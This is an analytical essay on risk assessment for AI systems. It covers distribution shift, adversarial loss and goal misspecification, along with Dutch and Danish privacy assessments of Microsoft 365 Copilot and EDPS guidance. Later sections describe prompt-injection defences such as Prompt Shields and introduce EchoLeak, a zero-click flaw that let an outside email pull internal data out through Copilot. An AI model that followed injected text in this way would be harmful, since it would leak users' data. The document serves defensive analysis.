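# Risk assessment for the robustness and behavioural safety of AI systems

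## Risk, privacy and security assessment, and how learning systems fail

Risk assessment means working out how a system could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to use the system, change it or avoid it. Engineers have long done this for nuclear plants, aircraft and the transport of dangerous chemicals. Organisations that deploy AI usually rely on two tools from ordinary office computing: the privacy impact assessment, which covers personal data, and the security analysis, which covers attackers. Both tools predate present-day AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data and can cause harm even when nobody has mishandled personal data or attacked anything.

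### Hazard, risk and threat

Writers on AI often use these three words interchangeably. Khlaaf (2023) objected to this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. Each word comes from a field with its own methods, and a developer who uses the words without the methods can give customers a false sense of safety.

A hazard is a condition in which a system can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A car whose camera works poorly in the dark is hazardous even when the street is empty. Definitions differ slightly, but the difference matters little. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that advanced AI is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an event or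 activity.

Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity, a definition also used in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act. Khlaaf takes "combined" to mean multiplied. In her example, the hazard is a language model's answers favouring some groups of people over others. She rates the severity as "critical", since many people could suffer serious consequences, and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, so the resulting score is rough. Multiplying can also give very different harms the same score. For example, a harm of severity 1 in every tenth use scores the same as a harm of severity 100 in every thousandth.

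In the narrow sense, a threat is a possible hostile act against a system, as distinct from an accident. Many security professionals define the word more broadly, which affects what problems they can find in their analyses.

### What the two instruments are for

A privacy impact assessment is a study of how a system handles personal data, which an organisation carries out before putting the system to use. The official US definition is in *privacy impact assessment (PIA)*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By that definition, the assessor checks that the handling of information follows law and policy, then works out the risks and effects of collecting, using, storing, sharing and disposing of information that identifies people. The assessor also looks for protections and other ways of handling the information that would lower those risks. The assessment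 is meant to protect the people whom the data describe, who are often not the system's users and may not know that it exists. The result is a formal document as well as an analysis, so an outsider can check afterwards what the organisation considered. EU law requires its own form, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

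A security analysis examines who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. The analyst wants to preserve confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody alters the data or the system without authority) and availability (the system works when people need it). NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a standard manual for US federal agencies, tells the analyst to identify threats, the vulnerabilities they could exploit, the harm that would follow and its likelihood. It gives priority to protecting the organisation's own operations and assets, but also covers individuals, other organisations and the nation. Officials use the resulting ranked set of risks to decide, for example, which safeguards to install and whether to authorise the system to run. NIST adds that any such assessment is valid only for a limited time, because systems, their surroundings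 and threats all change.

NIST uses the broad definition of "threat", which includes human error, hardware and software failures, and natural disasters. The manual gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious or careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut. Under this definition, a security analyst does consider harm without an attacker. But the harm has to come about through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. A model that runs normally on unaltered data and gives a wrong answer does not fit easily into any of these categories.

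According to Khlaaf, security engineers try to stop the surroundings from harming the system, while safety engineers try to stop the system from harming its surroundings. It is disputed whether a safety analysis can include the security analysis. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a data protection course on an EU website, instead defines security as concerned with malicious interference and safety as concerned with harm that involves no attacker. This includes harm from systems that work exactly as their makers intended, such as a chatbot built to defraud its users.

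### Why learned behaviour strains both

A conventional program follows rules that its programmers wrote, and even if a rule is wrong, an engineer can look for it in the code. Developers of a machine learning model instead choose the model's structure, collect the data and set an objective function, which is a quantity for the training procedure to increase or decrease. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET at Georgetown University, explains that this function governs how the model changes in training. The model's behaviour results from that training. According to Khlaaf, a model's design determines how it learns but leaves open what it will learn. OpenAI, a leading developer, makes the same point in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

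Researchers can test how far a model's design leaves its behaviour open. For *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), Google Research trained sets of models of kinds in practical use. Within each set, almost nothing varied except the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting state and the order in which it sees its data. The models in a set did equally well on the standard test, but in every domain the researchers tried, they differed in ways that mattered for real use. Two models can therefore share a design, a dataset and a test score and still behave differently, and an assessor cannot learn from the design documents which of them is about to go into service.

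Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that neural networks can memorise personal details from their training data and that researchers have extracted whole training examples from finished models. A privacy assessment that covers only where the data files are stored and who may open them therefore misses the personal data held in the model itself. Data protection law, read broadly, also covers some of a model's outputs about people. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a university that uses a model to find students at risk of dropping out, and the model wrongly flags those who have jobs or care for relatives. The chapter treats wrongful assessments of this kind as a breach of the legal principle that personal data must be accurate. An assessor who reads the law that way will ask about error rates, which an assessor who reads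 it as a set of rules on collection and storage would miss.

Much of a security analyst's work is looking for ways to make a system depart from what it should do. This is difficult with a learned model, which has no written account of what it should do in each case. Khlaaf adds that several techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary code, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), do not carry over to learned models. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that even developers often find it hard to predict how general-purpose models will behave.

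The older methods still have some use on AI, because a model runs inside ordinary software, whose bugs can do damage. Khlaaf mentions a case in which a "not a number" error in the code led to uncontrolled acceleration.

### The failures in symbols

Write x for an input, say an image, and y for the right answer. The model's output is f(x). A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) gives the size of the mistake, and in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let P be the distribution from which the training examples come, meaning how often each pair of input and answer turns up. The expected loss under P is

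L(P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With the simple loss, this is the error rate. Developers estimate it on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. As Tan and colleagues observe, developers who rely on this estimate assume that the data the system meets in use will have the same distribution as the training data, which is often false.

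Distribution shift is the case where it is false. The system meets a distribution Q, different from P, and the loss that counts is

L(Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

A distribution over pairs of inputs and answers factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x). P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input, and either can change.

In an input shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each output given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. Tan and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained on Swedish roads and then used in Australia, where it encounters kangaroos. The correct label for a kangaroo is the same in both countries, but the car's training data included no kangaroos.

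In a relation shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. Tan and colleagues describe a property company whose automated system bought more than 6,000 houses after its price forecasts went wrong during the COVID-19 pandemic, at a loss of over 420 million dollars. They do not call this a relation shift, but at least part of the failure can naturally be read as one, because the same house no longer fetched the same price. An operator can notice an input shift by monitoring the inputs, but a relation shift may leave them looking normal, so that the operator finds out only when the true answers arrive.

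Adversarial vulnerability is the possibility that someone makes the model fail on purpose, by choosing its inputs or by tampering with its training data. For inputs, let A be the set of things the attacker can do, and let Pₐ be the distribution that the model meets when the attacker does a. The worst-case loss is

W(A) = the maximum of L(Pₐ) over all a in A.

The worst-case error rate depends on A, which defines what the attacker may do. If the attacker may submit any input, the rate is 100% for every imperfect model, because one input that the model gets wrong is enough. Researchers who work on images therefore usually let the attacker change an image x only slightly, to some x′ in a small neighbourhood N(x) where the right answer is still y. The loss is then E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with the maximum over x′ in N(x) and the average over P. Even faint noise that a person would ignore can make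 a model misclassify an image. Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, requires additional notation because the attacker changes f itself.

A good test score is weak evidence of how a system will perform under attack, because L(P) is an average and W(A) is a maximum. A one-in-a-million input adds almost nothing to L(P), but if an attacker can produce it at will, it can determine W(A) on its own.

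Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings differ from those on which its developers built and tested it. A system is robust if L(Q) stays near L(P) for every Q that it may plausibly meet, and W(A) stays low for every attacker it may plausibly face. Plausible cases are those within the system's operational domain, which is the stated set of conditions, users and uses for which developers design and assess it. Khlaaf borrows this idea from automated driving, where approval for a motorway in clear weather does not extend to city streets in snow.

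Behavioural failure is harmful conduct that a model has learned and that appears in ordinary use, with no attacker and no conventional software fault. It needs a second function. Let h(x, f(x)) be the harm that people suffer when the model gives the output f(x), and let

H(P) = E[h(x, f(x))], with x drawn from P.

A behavioural failure is a case in which H is high in ordinary use although the measured loss L may be low. This can happen without any shift, because the ℓ that the developers wrote may leave out some of what h contains. Bengio and colleagues call one common cause goal misspecification, where the objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developers wanted. Tan and colleagues give the example of the automated essay grader for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. The grader favoured long words and long essays over relevant content and marked memorised text too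 highly. A grader like that could agree quite well with human markers on average and still give unfairly low marks to a student who writes short, plain sentences. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats goal misspecification as a well-established hazard and raises the question of whether it is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that schemes against its makers. The essay grader suggests that it is a hazard in ordinary systems too.

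Developers can compute L from a file of test examples, but nobody can estimate H until someone has specified what counts as harm and to whom.

### A detector by day and by night

Take a camera system that detects pedestrians. It errs on 2% of daylight images and on 20% of night images. If 10% of the images come from the night, the error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

Suppose the developers trained and tested on that mixture. They report 3.8%, and the figure is correct. A city then buys the system for streets where half of the images come from the night:

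0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The error rate has nearly tripled, although the model is exactly the same. This is a pure input shift, and a mild one, because the system's inputs already included night images and only their share has changed. With a share n of night images, the error rate is 2% + n × 18%. Calculating the error rate for any city in advance therefore requires the separate rates for day and night images, not just the overall 3.8%.

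An attacker who wants to pass unseen and can choose when to come will come at night, when the detector errs 20% of the time. Here the set A has two members, day and night, and the maximum is over those two. The attacker doesn't need to hack anything and only has to know the time. An attacker who could also find an image that the detector always gets wrong would succeed much more than 20% of the time.

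A relation shift would make this calculation invalid. If the city decides that a person on an electric scooter now counts as a pedestrian, the right answer changes for some images. The 2% and 20% figures are then out of date, and reweighting them gives a precise but wrong number.

A behavioural failure can occur even in daylight, where the detector's error rate is 2%. Suppose wheelchair users appear in 1% of the images and the detector misses all of them because it has learned to look for walking legs. These misses make up half of all errors, but the overall error rate is still 2%. The loss counts each miss as one mistake, although the detector does not work at all for wheelchair users.

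A privacy assessor looking at this camera would ask who stores the footage, for how long and who may watch it. A security analyst would ask who could get into the camera, and a good one might think of the attacker with the clock. No one is clearly responsible for considering the 11% or the wheelchair users.

### The claim of Tan and colleagues

In 2022, Tan and colleagues compared algorithmic impact assessments, which deal with how automated decisions affect people, with risk assessments for software. They argued that both lacked detail on the risks specific to machine learning.

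They judge software risk methods partly by counting the entries in lists of risks. One established list has twelve entries, and only safety concerns users, society or the environment. Another has sixty-four, and only two (safety and human factors) concern users. Nearly all the other entries on both lists concern danger to the project or the organisation behind it. The methods were also developed for software that behaves deterministically. By their account, impact assessments do consider harm to people, but they focus mainly on discrimination or fail to trace the harm to a developer's decision. For example, the Canadian government's questionnaire for automated decisions covers many topics but doesn't examine the system itself in detail, so an organisation can learn that its system may hurt people without learning which part to fix.

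The claim should be treated with caution because it rests on a reading of published frameworks, and an experienced assessor can do more than the form requires. It also dates from 2022, and governments have since written frameworks specifically for AI. What holds for algorithmic impact assessments and software risk assessments may not hold for the related privacy impact assessments and security analyses. Tan and colleagues could draw on a large body of research about attacks such as doctored inputs, poisoned data and model theft, so any gap is probably widest where there is no attacker. Their own list also lacks a separate heading for harmful behaviour that a model acquires in its original training, which has to go under design or data. The heading "emergent behavior" covers only what a system picks up after its release, by further learning or by interacting with other systems.

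We therefore don't yet know whether the claim is true of privacy and security assessment as organisations practise them, and testing it requires looking at real assessments and real failures. It would count against the claim if a privacy assessor caught a model's wrong answers before release, or if a security analyst foresaw a harm that needed no attacker. It would count in the claim's favour if a system passed both reviews and then hurt people in ordinary use.

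## Privacy assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built on large language models that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. When a user types a request, Copilot searches the emails, documents and chats that the user has permission to open, passes the results to the model, and returns an answer, a summary or a draft. Microsoft calls the search step grounding. Public bodies in the Netherlands and Denmark have published privacy assessments of Copilot, which show what privacy assessors look for when they assess a language model.

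### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. A ministry that wants to use Copilot must therefore assess it, even though Microsoft built and runs it.

Article 35 always requires a DPIA in three cases: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. In other cases, it requires one if the risk is likely to be high. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish DPIA of Copilot, explains how authorities assess this. A controller should usually consider a DPIA if its plans meet two of the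 criteria published by European regulators. The Danish regulator always requires one for a new technology that meets at least one further criterion.

The document must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. The controller must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and ask the affected people for their views where appropriate. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. If the risk remains high after the measures, the controller must consult the regulator under Article 36 before starting the processing.

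The GDPR's preamble lists discrimination, financial loss and physical harm among the possible consequences of processing personal data, so an assessor may look well beyond leaks. However, in a 2022 decision known as the Chromebook case, the Danish regulator told controllers to check first that the processing is lawful when it runs as intended, and then to look for unintended deviations, such as collecting too much data or failing to delete it. A language model that invents a fact is hard to place in this scheme, because it is running as its makers built it.

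### Four high risks in the Netherlands

SLM Rijk is the unit in the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security that deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon on behalf of central government. It had the consultancy Privacy Company assess Copilot and announced the outcome in a memo, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). (A FRAIA is a Dutch assessment of an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights.) Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025) points out that the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covered only privacy and left out the risk that staff would share business secrets.

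The assessors found four high risks. Judging by the list of concerns that Microsoft later answered, these were:

- how long Microsoft kept diagnostic data
- what people received when they asked to see their own data
- how clearly Microsoft described the data that Copilot sends back to it
- whether the personal data in Copilot's answers was accurate

Only the last of these is about the model's behaviour. The others could have come up with any cloud service.

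IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, also warned that Copilot cannot take the nature of the data into account unless an organisation has labelled its sensitive files and set tight access rights. Without these measures, a misfiled personnel report that nobody would have found before can appear in an answer to a colleague.

In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported two medium risks and nine low ones. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, commissioned the update, which covered the paid education licence. The medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's replies and the 18-month retention of pseudonymised metadata about its use. The low ratings held only if each institution took the recommended measures, which included blocking Copilot's access to the search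 engine Bing, writing a policy on generative AI and seriously monitoring the quality of work produced with Copilot. SURF advised restraint and warned that it might raise the medium risks to high again if Microsoft did too little.

According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the assessors documented answers in which Copilot had made up information about people, including academic papers that do not exist. This was a behavioural failure, since nobody had attacked Copilot and no data had leaked. The privacy assessment covered it because a false statement about an identifiable person is inaccurate personal data, which the GDPR forbids. Copilot was already on sale, but the assessors' advice reached public bodies that had not yet decided whether to use it.

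Filtering makes the accuracy problem harder to judge. Microsoft has added a "Workplace Harms" filter meant to stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their workplace messages. Privacy Company wanted customers to be able to switch off or adjust this filter and the one for harmful content, and cited the lack of this option as one reason for the medium ratings. Because removing part of an answer can make the rest misleading, SURF asked institutions to pass on complaints about wrong filtering as well as wrong facts. Complaints will undercount both problems, because people may never see the summaries in which Copilot misdescribes them.

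The accuracy risk was still medium after the reassessment of May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports Microsoft's reply that customers can use Copilot in line with the GDPR's accuracy principle because it supports users and does not make decisions for them. Microsoft said that users should review the output and read it in context, and that organisations must ensure users know they are dealing with generative AI. In an earlier reply, Microsoft had called inaccurate output a shared responsibility and pointed to its certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI.

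This reply establishes who should check the answers, but not how often they are wrong or how often a busy employee would notice. A customer needs both figures to judge whether checking is enough. The certificate does not provide them either, because it covers how a company manages AI. Retention is different because Microsoft could promise a new policy by a set date. It did so in a letter that its communications lead, Belghmidi, published, committing the company to act by 4 April 2025. A supplier cannot promise that a language model will stop inventing things by a set date.

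### Eleven risks in Denmark

Økonomistyrelsen, the Danish agency for public finance, and Statens It, which runs computer systems for about 42,000 government users, wrote their DPIA as a template for many authorities. It covers three uses of Copilot by staff: internal work such as speeches and tender documents, a support chat for questions about personnel rules or accounts, and casework about citizens, including drafts of decisions. It does not cover fully automated decisions, profiling or a chatbot for the public.

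Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It scored each risk on two four-point scales, one for consequence, from "insignificant" to "devastating", and one for likelihood, from "unlikely" to "expected". Their ratings for citizen casework, where the stakes are highest, were as follows.

| Risk | Likelihood before measures | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody is responsible for Copilot's risks | Likely | High | Medium |
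| 2. Staff use it beyond the agreed purposes | Likely | High | Medium |
| 3. Misuse through ignorance of its limits | Less likely | High | Medium |
| 4. Hallucination leads to wrong decisions or advice | Likely | High | Medium |
| 5. Bias leads to unjustified discrimination | Likely | High | Medium |
| 6. Over-reliance on output weakens human review | Likely | High | Medium |
| 7. Decisions become automated in practice | Likely | High | Medium |
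| 8. Microsoft trains models on the data | Unlikely | Medium | Medium |
| 9. Staff use it to profile people | Less likely | High | Medium |
| 10. Changed terms or functions harm people | Likely, for new functions | High | Medium |
| 11. Web searches send personal data to Microsoft | Less likely | High | Medium |

The agencies initially rated ten of the eleven risks high, but ended with all eleven at medium. For each of the ten, they left the consequence at "very serious" and lowered the likelihood to "unlikely". They rated the eleventh risk, the training of models on government data, unlikely from the start and accepted it; Microsoft's contract rules out such training. For internal work, they rated most of the remaining risks low. Since no risk stayed high, the agencies concluded that they did not have to consult the regulator.

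The agencies rated this risk "unlikely", which on their own scale means it can be regarded as almost ruled out. They also wrote that errors and hallucinations are a direct and unavoidable result of Copilot's design. The two statements are compatible only because the agencies scored the risk of a hallucination ending up in a decision or in someone's advice, which an employee can prevent by catching the error.

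Suppose a share p of Copilot's drafts contain an error that would change the decision, and reviewers miss a share m of those errors. The share of wrong decisions is then p × m. If 5% of drafts contain such an error and reviewers miss one in five, 1% of decisions are wrong. Wrong decisions are almost ruled out only if p or m is close to zero. Risk 6, over-reliance, concerns the size of m. The agencies relied on human review to reduce the hallucination risk, and separately reduced the risk that human review fails, mainly through training and guidelines.

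Some of the agencies' measures would help an authority estimate m. Reviewers are to have regular exercises with AI-written texts that contain mistakes, and the share of mistakes they miss is a direct estimate. The agencies also want authorities to record how often caseworkers overturn Copilot's drafts, and they note that a very low rate may mean that nobody is checking. Good drafts would also produce a low rate, so it would be informative only together with the exercise results. However, authorities would collect this evidence during use, starting with a two-month pilot, after the ratings in the table have been made.

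On the likelihood scale, an event is "expected" if the organisation has experienced it in the past twelve months or the press often mentions it, and "likely" if the press mentions it about once a year. This is reasonable for lost laptops, but for a model's errors it measures how much attention they have attracted, so an error that nobody has noticed gets a low score. The agencies also left out purely hypothetical scenarios, which almost by definition excludes many failures of a new kind of system.

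They also applied the scales somewhat inconsistently. They rated a likely event with insignificant consequences as medium risk when the problem was unclear responsibility, but as low risk when it was use beyond the agreed purposes. These inconsistencies hardly affect the conclusion, but they suggest that the ratings are not very precise.

The agency's data protection officer praised the analysis as thorough but noted a weakness in that, for nine of the eleven risks, much of the risk reduction depends on governance, instructions, staff behaviour and human control. Such measures work only if staff know and follow them and someone checks that they do. The officer added that the risk of decisions becoming automated in practice could grow over time.

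Even so, the Danish assessors noticed possible problems with the model that a narrow privacy review would have missed. They noted that nobody had tested the content filter in Danish. In discussing bias, they warned that the models had not been trained on the kinds of cases Danish authorities handle and might not predict the right result in some of them. Both concerns are about distribution shift, though the assessors did not use the term, and they measured neither. The risk analysis covers only deciding what to use Copilot for, using it and monitoring it. It leaves out design, training and testing because the authorities buy Copilot as a finished product.

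### Prompt injection and changes to the model

The Danish assessors, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, include no attack by an outsider among their eleven risks, but they discuss prompt injection in the chapter on security. They describe a Microsoft safeguard called Prompt Shields, which looks for four kinds of attack in what a user types: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations placed inside the prompt, role play, and encoded text. They also quote Microsoft on attacks that arrive from elsewhere, such as in a document that Copilot reads. Microsoft defends against these with classifiers that detect such text, by requiring a person to approve sensitive actions such as sending an email, and by removing unnecessary routes by which data could leave. Microsoft adds that the attacker can reach only what the user can reach.

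That last limit is weaker than it sounds. The Danish assessors quote the Norwegian data protection authority, which compared Copilot to a clone of the user and warned that it easily digs up information from obscure places. In the Norwegian authority's experience, personal data is very commonly stored where the wrong people can open it. The assessors assumed that each authority has its access rights in order before it starts. They relied for the defences on Microsoft's documentation of October 2024, which predates the 2025 disclosure of EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Copilot.

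The assessors also told each authority to carry out its own security assessment under Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires protection appropriate to the risk. The Copilot DPIA builds on an earlier one for Microsoft 365 as a whole, which also leaves the security assessment to each authority. The current version of that general DPIA, Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), excludes AI products and lists four risks, all about Microsoft's handling of data: poor transparency, use for other purposes, excessive collection and weak anonymisation. The assessors named prompt injection and described the supplier's defences against it, but they did not score the risk, and whether anyone tests those defences depends on each authority.

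Risk 10 on the list covers changes to the product. Microsoft's contract keeps the data protection terms fixed during a subscription, but lets the company attach new terms to new features. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It considered it less likely that Microsoft would change the terms to people's disadvantage, and likely that it would add functions that allow new and perhaps intrusive uses of data. Authorities are to check the contract and the functions according to a yearly calendar. They can also prepare an exit plan, which is realistic because they can do their work without Copilot.

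This covers changes that Microsoft announces. A supplier can also replace or retrain the model behind an existing function while the contract and the menus stay the same. Google Research's random-seed experiment suggests that the new model may score just as well on tests but make errors about different people than the old one did. The Danish plan to check samples of Copilot's output might detect this, if the samples are large enough and someone compares them over time. Article 35 requires a review when the risk changes, but an authority has to notice the change first.

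### The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) applies the privacy method to machine learning in more depth than either DPIA of Copilot. The guidance supplements the EDPS's instructions for DPIAs. It does not bind Dutch or Danish ministries, which answer to their national regulators.

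For each risk, the EDPS guidance names the stages of a system's life at which it can arise and the technical measures that could reduce it. This is a good answer to Tan and colleagues, who complained in 2022 that impact assessments often failed to trace harm back to a developer's decision. Overfitting, for example, occurs when a model learns the details and noise of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. To reduce it, the guidance suggests that developers stop training when results on a separate validation set begin to worsen, remove less important parts of the model, penalise large weights, or ignore randomly chosen neurons during training so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them.

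The EDPS also covers data drift, which it defines as a change over time in the statistical properties of the input data. Its example is a credit-scoring model trained in a stable economy and then used in a crisis, when inflation and unemployment change sharply. The measures are to monitor the distribution and quality of incoming data, retrain the model regularly or when its performance drops, and let users report odd results. The definition describes an input shift, but an economic crisis probably brings a relation shift as well, because applicants with the same income and debts become more likely to default. Retraining after a drop in performance would deal with that, but only once enough borrowers have defaulted for the drop to show.

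Among its measures against inaccurate output, the EDPS lists testing with rare and extreme cases and with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Adversarial testing is a useful addition to a privacy document, but the guidance does not specify A, the set of things the attacker may do, so two testers could both follow the advice and report very different results. Under security, the EDPS also mentions poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs made to evade detection. It has three detailed security entries, on models that reveal their training data, breaches of stored data, and leaks through the interfaces that connect programs, but none specifically on prompt injection.

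The guidance distinguishes legal accuracy from statistical accuracy. Legal accuracy requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. Statistical accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. According to the EDPS, an organisation that fails to measure statistical accuracy may put a model into service that produces false personal data, and so break the legal duty.

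If a benefits office uses a model to record which of 10,000 claimants live alone, and the model is right 98% of the time, the office will hold false records about 200 people. An engineer may be satisfied with that result, but each of those people can demand a correction, however accurate the model is on average. The legal concept of accuracy gives the engineer little help, because it doesn't specify an error rate at which the office should stop using the model.

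A statistically sound output can also lead to false information about a person. A score of 0.8 may be a good estimate, in that about eight in ten people with that score have the condition in question. The EDPS describes a medical tool whose users read such a score as a definite diagnosis. The false information enters when a doctor records the diagnosis as a fact. An assessor therefore has to examine both the quality of the output and how staff use it, and the Danish assessors put most of their effort into the latter.

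The EDPS treats buyers differently from the Danish agencies. It lists verification and validation as a stage for systems that an institution buys as well as for those it builds, so in its view the assessment of a finished product should still cover testing. Buyers should ask the supplier how it tested the model, with what data and results, and how it handled unusual cases. They should also ask for error rates by group, including how often the model misses true cases.

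The EDPS bases its analysis on a definition of risk. In this definition, the source of a risk is the processing of personal data when an institution buys, develops or uses an AI system. The event is a breach of a data protection rule, which serves as a proxy for interference with people's rights. The consequence is the harm to those people. Because of this definition, the EDPS writes "training personal data" even where it explains a general technique like dropping neurons.

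Technical failures therefore appear under the legal principle they might breach. Overfitting comes under fairness, drift under accuracy, and data tampering under security, although all three can produce the same wrong answer. An institution could assign them to different people, none of whom would calculate the overall error rate. More importantly, a failure that involves no personal data has no source, and so does not count as a risk in this sense.

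### The same drift in a credit model and a bridge model

Two hypothetical models each err on 2% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. One decides whether loan applicants are creditworthy, and its unfamiliar inputs are applicants whose finances have recently been through a crisis. The other marks cracks in photographs of concrete bridges, and its unfamiliar inputs are photographs of wet concrete. At first, 10% of each model's inputs are unfamiliar. Then a recession raises that share to 50% for the credit model, and a rainy winter does the same for the bridge model. As with the pedestrian detector by day and night, the error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%, so each model makes 1,100 mistakes in 10,000 cases instead of 380.

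A privacy assessor who follows the EDPS guidance should find the drift in the credit model, because both the inputs and the verdict on each applicant are personal data. The guidance describes almost exactly this case and provides remedies. Article 35 of the GDPR very probably requires a DPIA as well, because the model evaluates people automatically and the result can lead to a loan being refused.

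A privacy assessor has nothing to assess in the bridge model, because neither a photograph of concrete nor the statement that it shows no crack identifies anybody. The drift and the remedies are the same, since one can monitor the brightness and texture of photographs just as one monitors incomes. The harm may be far worse, because a missed crack can kill people, but the GDPR recognises physical harm only where it results from the processing of personal data.

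The method can apply to the bridge model if the drone that takes the photographs accidentally captures the faces of people walking across. The operator is then processing personal data and may need a DPIA. The assessor would ask whether the operator blurs the faces and how long it keeps the pictures. The assessment would still not cover the model's error rate for cracks, because a wrong answer about concrete is not inaccurate information about the people in the pictures.

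The pedestrian detector is somewhere between the two. Its images show identifiable people, so the guidance applies, and comparing missed cases by group would quickly expose a detector that never recognises wheelchair users. An assessor following the advice on representative data would also ask about the city's streets at night. So on a good reading of the EDPS guidance, someone is responsible for both problems. But if the camera were replaced with a coarse heat sensor that identifies nobody, the guidance would not cover the same miss rate for wheelchair users, even though the danger to them would be unchanged.

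### Wider privacy assessments or a separate one

The main argument for widening privacy assessments is that they already exist and have legal force. Organisations must do them before they start processing data and must tell a regulator about risks that stay high, and data protection officers comment on the assessments. A new kind of assessment would start without these requirements. The Dutch case also shows that a DPIA can influence a supplier. After the four high ratings, Microsoft made written commitments to a government customer, and the assessors checked on them twice.

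Supporters can also point out that the assessments, though officially about personal data, found hallucination, bias, over-reliance and a filter untested in the local language, which are all failures of learned behaviour. The EDPS says that the law it applies protects people's rights and freedoms, "including but not limited to" privacy. On that reading, assessors do not need a new mandate to ask whether a model treats people correctly.

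The same discussion has taken place in the United States, where federal agencies have to publish privacy impact assessments for many of their systems. In January 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, asked the public how these assessments could reduce privacy risks more effectively, including those that AI makes worse. The office took for granted that the assessments were worth improving. It also asked only about privacy risks, so even fully successful changes would not have helped agencies assess other kinds of risk.

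The case for a separate assessment is that, if personal data is the trigger, the most dangerous systems may go unassessed while harmless ones that handle names go through hundreds of pages of analysis. More guidance would not change this, because the limit is in the definition. The definition could be amended to cover any harm to people, but the result would be a general safety assessment that is still called a privacy assessment and is run by staff trained in data law.

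Even where the trigger for an assessment works, competence is a problem. The Danish DPIA is 245 pages long. Its long passages on contracts, subcontractors and transfers of data abroad are necessary, and lawyers prepared them carefully. But the agencies had no comparable support for their estimate that hallucinations would almost never lead to a wrong decision. They made it without an error rate for the drafts or for the reviewers. An engineer would probably have wanted both rates before signing a safety document.

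However, a second assessment takes time and can let each team assume that the other has dealt with a problem. This already happens to a mild degree in the Danish documents, where the general assessment leaves security to the Copilot assessment, which leaves it to each authority. The Netherlands nevertheless carried out a FRAIA alongside its DPIA, and the EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some uses, so European organisations will often have more than one document to keep consistent.

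These cases suggest it is better to widen privacy assessments for systems that process personal data and to require a separate assessment wherever a system's errors could seriously hurt someone, whatever data it uses. Where both apply, they can share one set of tests. The credit model's drift, for example, would be measured once as an error rate. The privacy assessor would use that rate to count the people with false records, and the safety assessor would treat it as a reason to retrain the model or stop using it.

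## A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak

The Danish agencies that assessed Copilot for privacy left each authority to analyse the product's security itself. An example of what such an analysis can find was already public. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, discovered that an outsider could get internal data out of a company by emailing one employee who used Copilot. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The group called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

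### From asset to route

A security analyst usually begins by listing the assets, which are the data and functions worth protecting. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where something passes from people or programs the organisation does not trust to ones it does. Next, the analyst describes the possible attackers, including what they want and what they can already do, and looks for routes by which they could cross a boundary and reach an asset. Each route gets a severity score so that the organisation knows which to close first.

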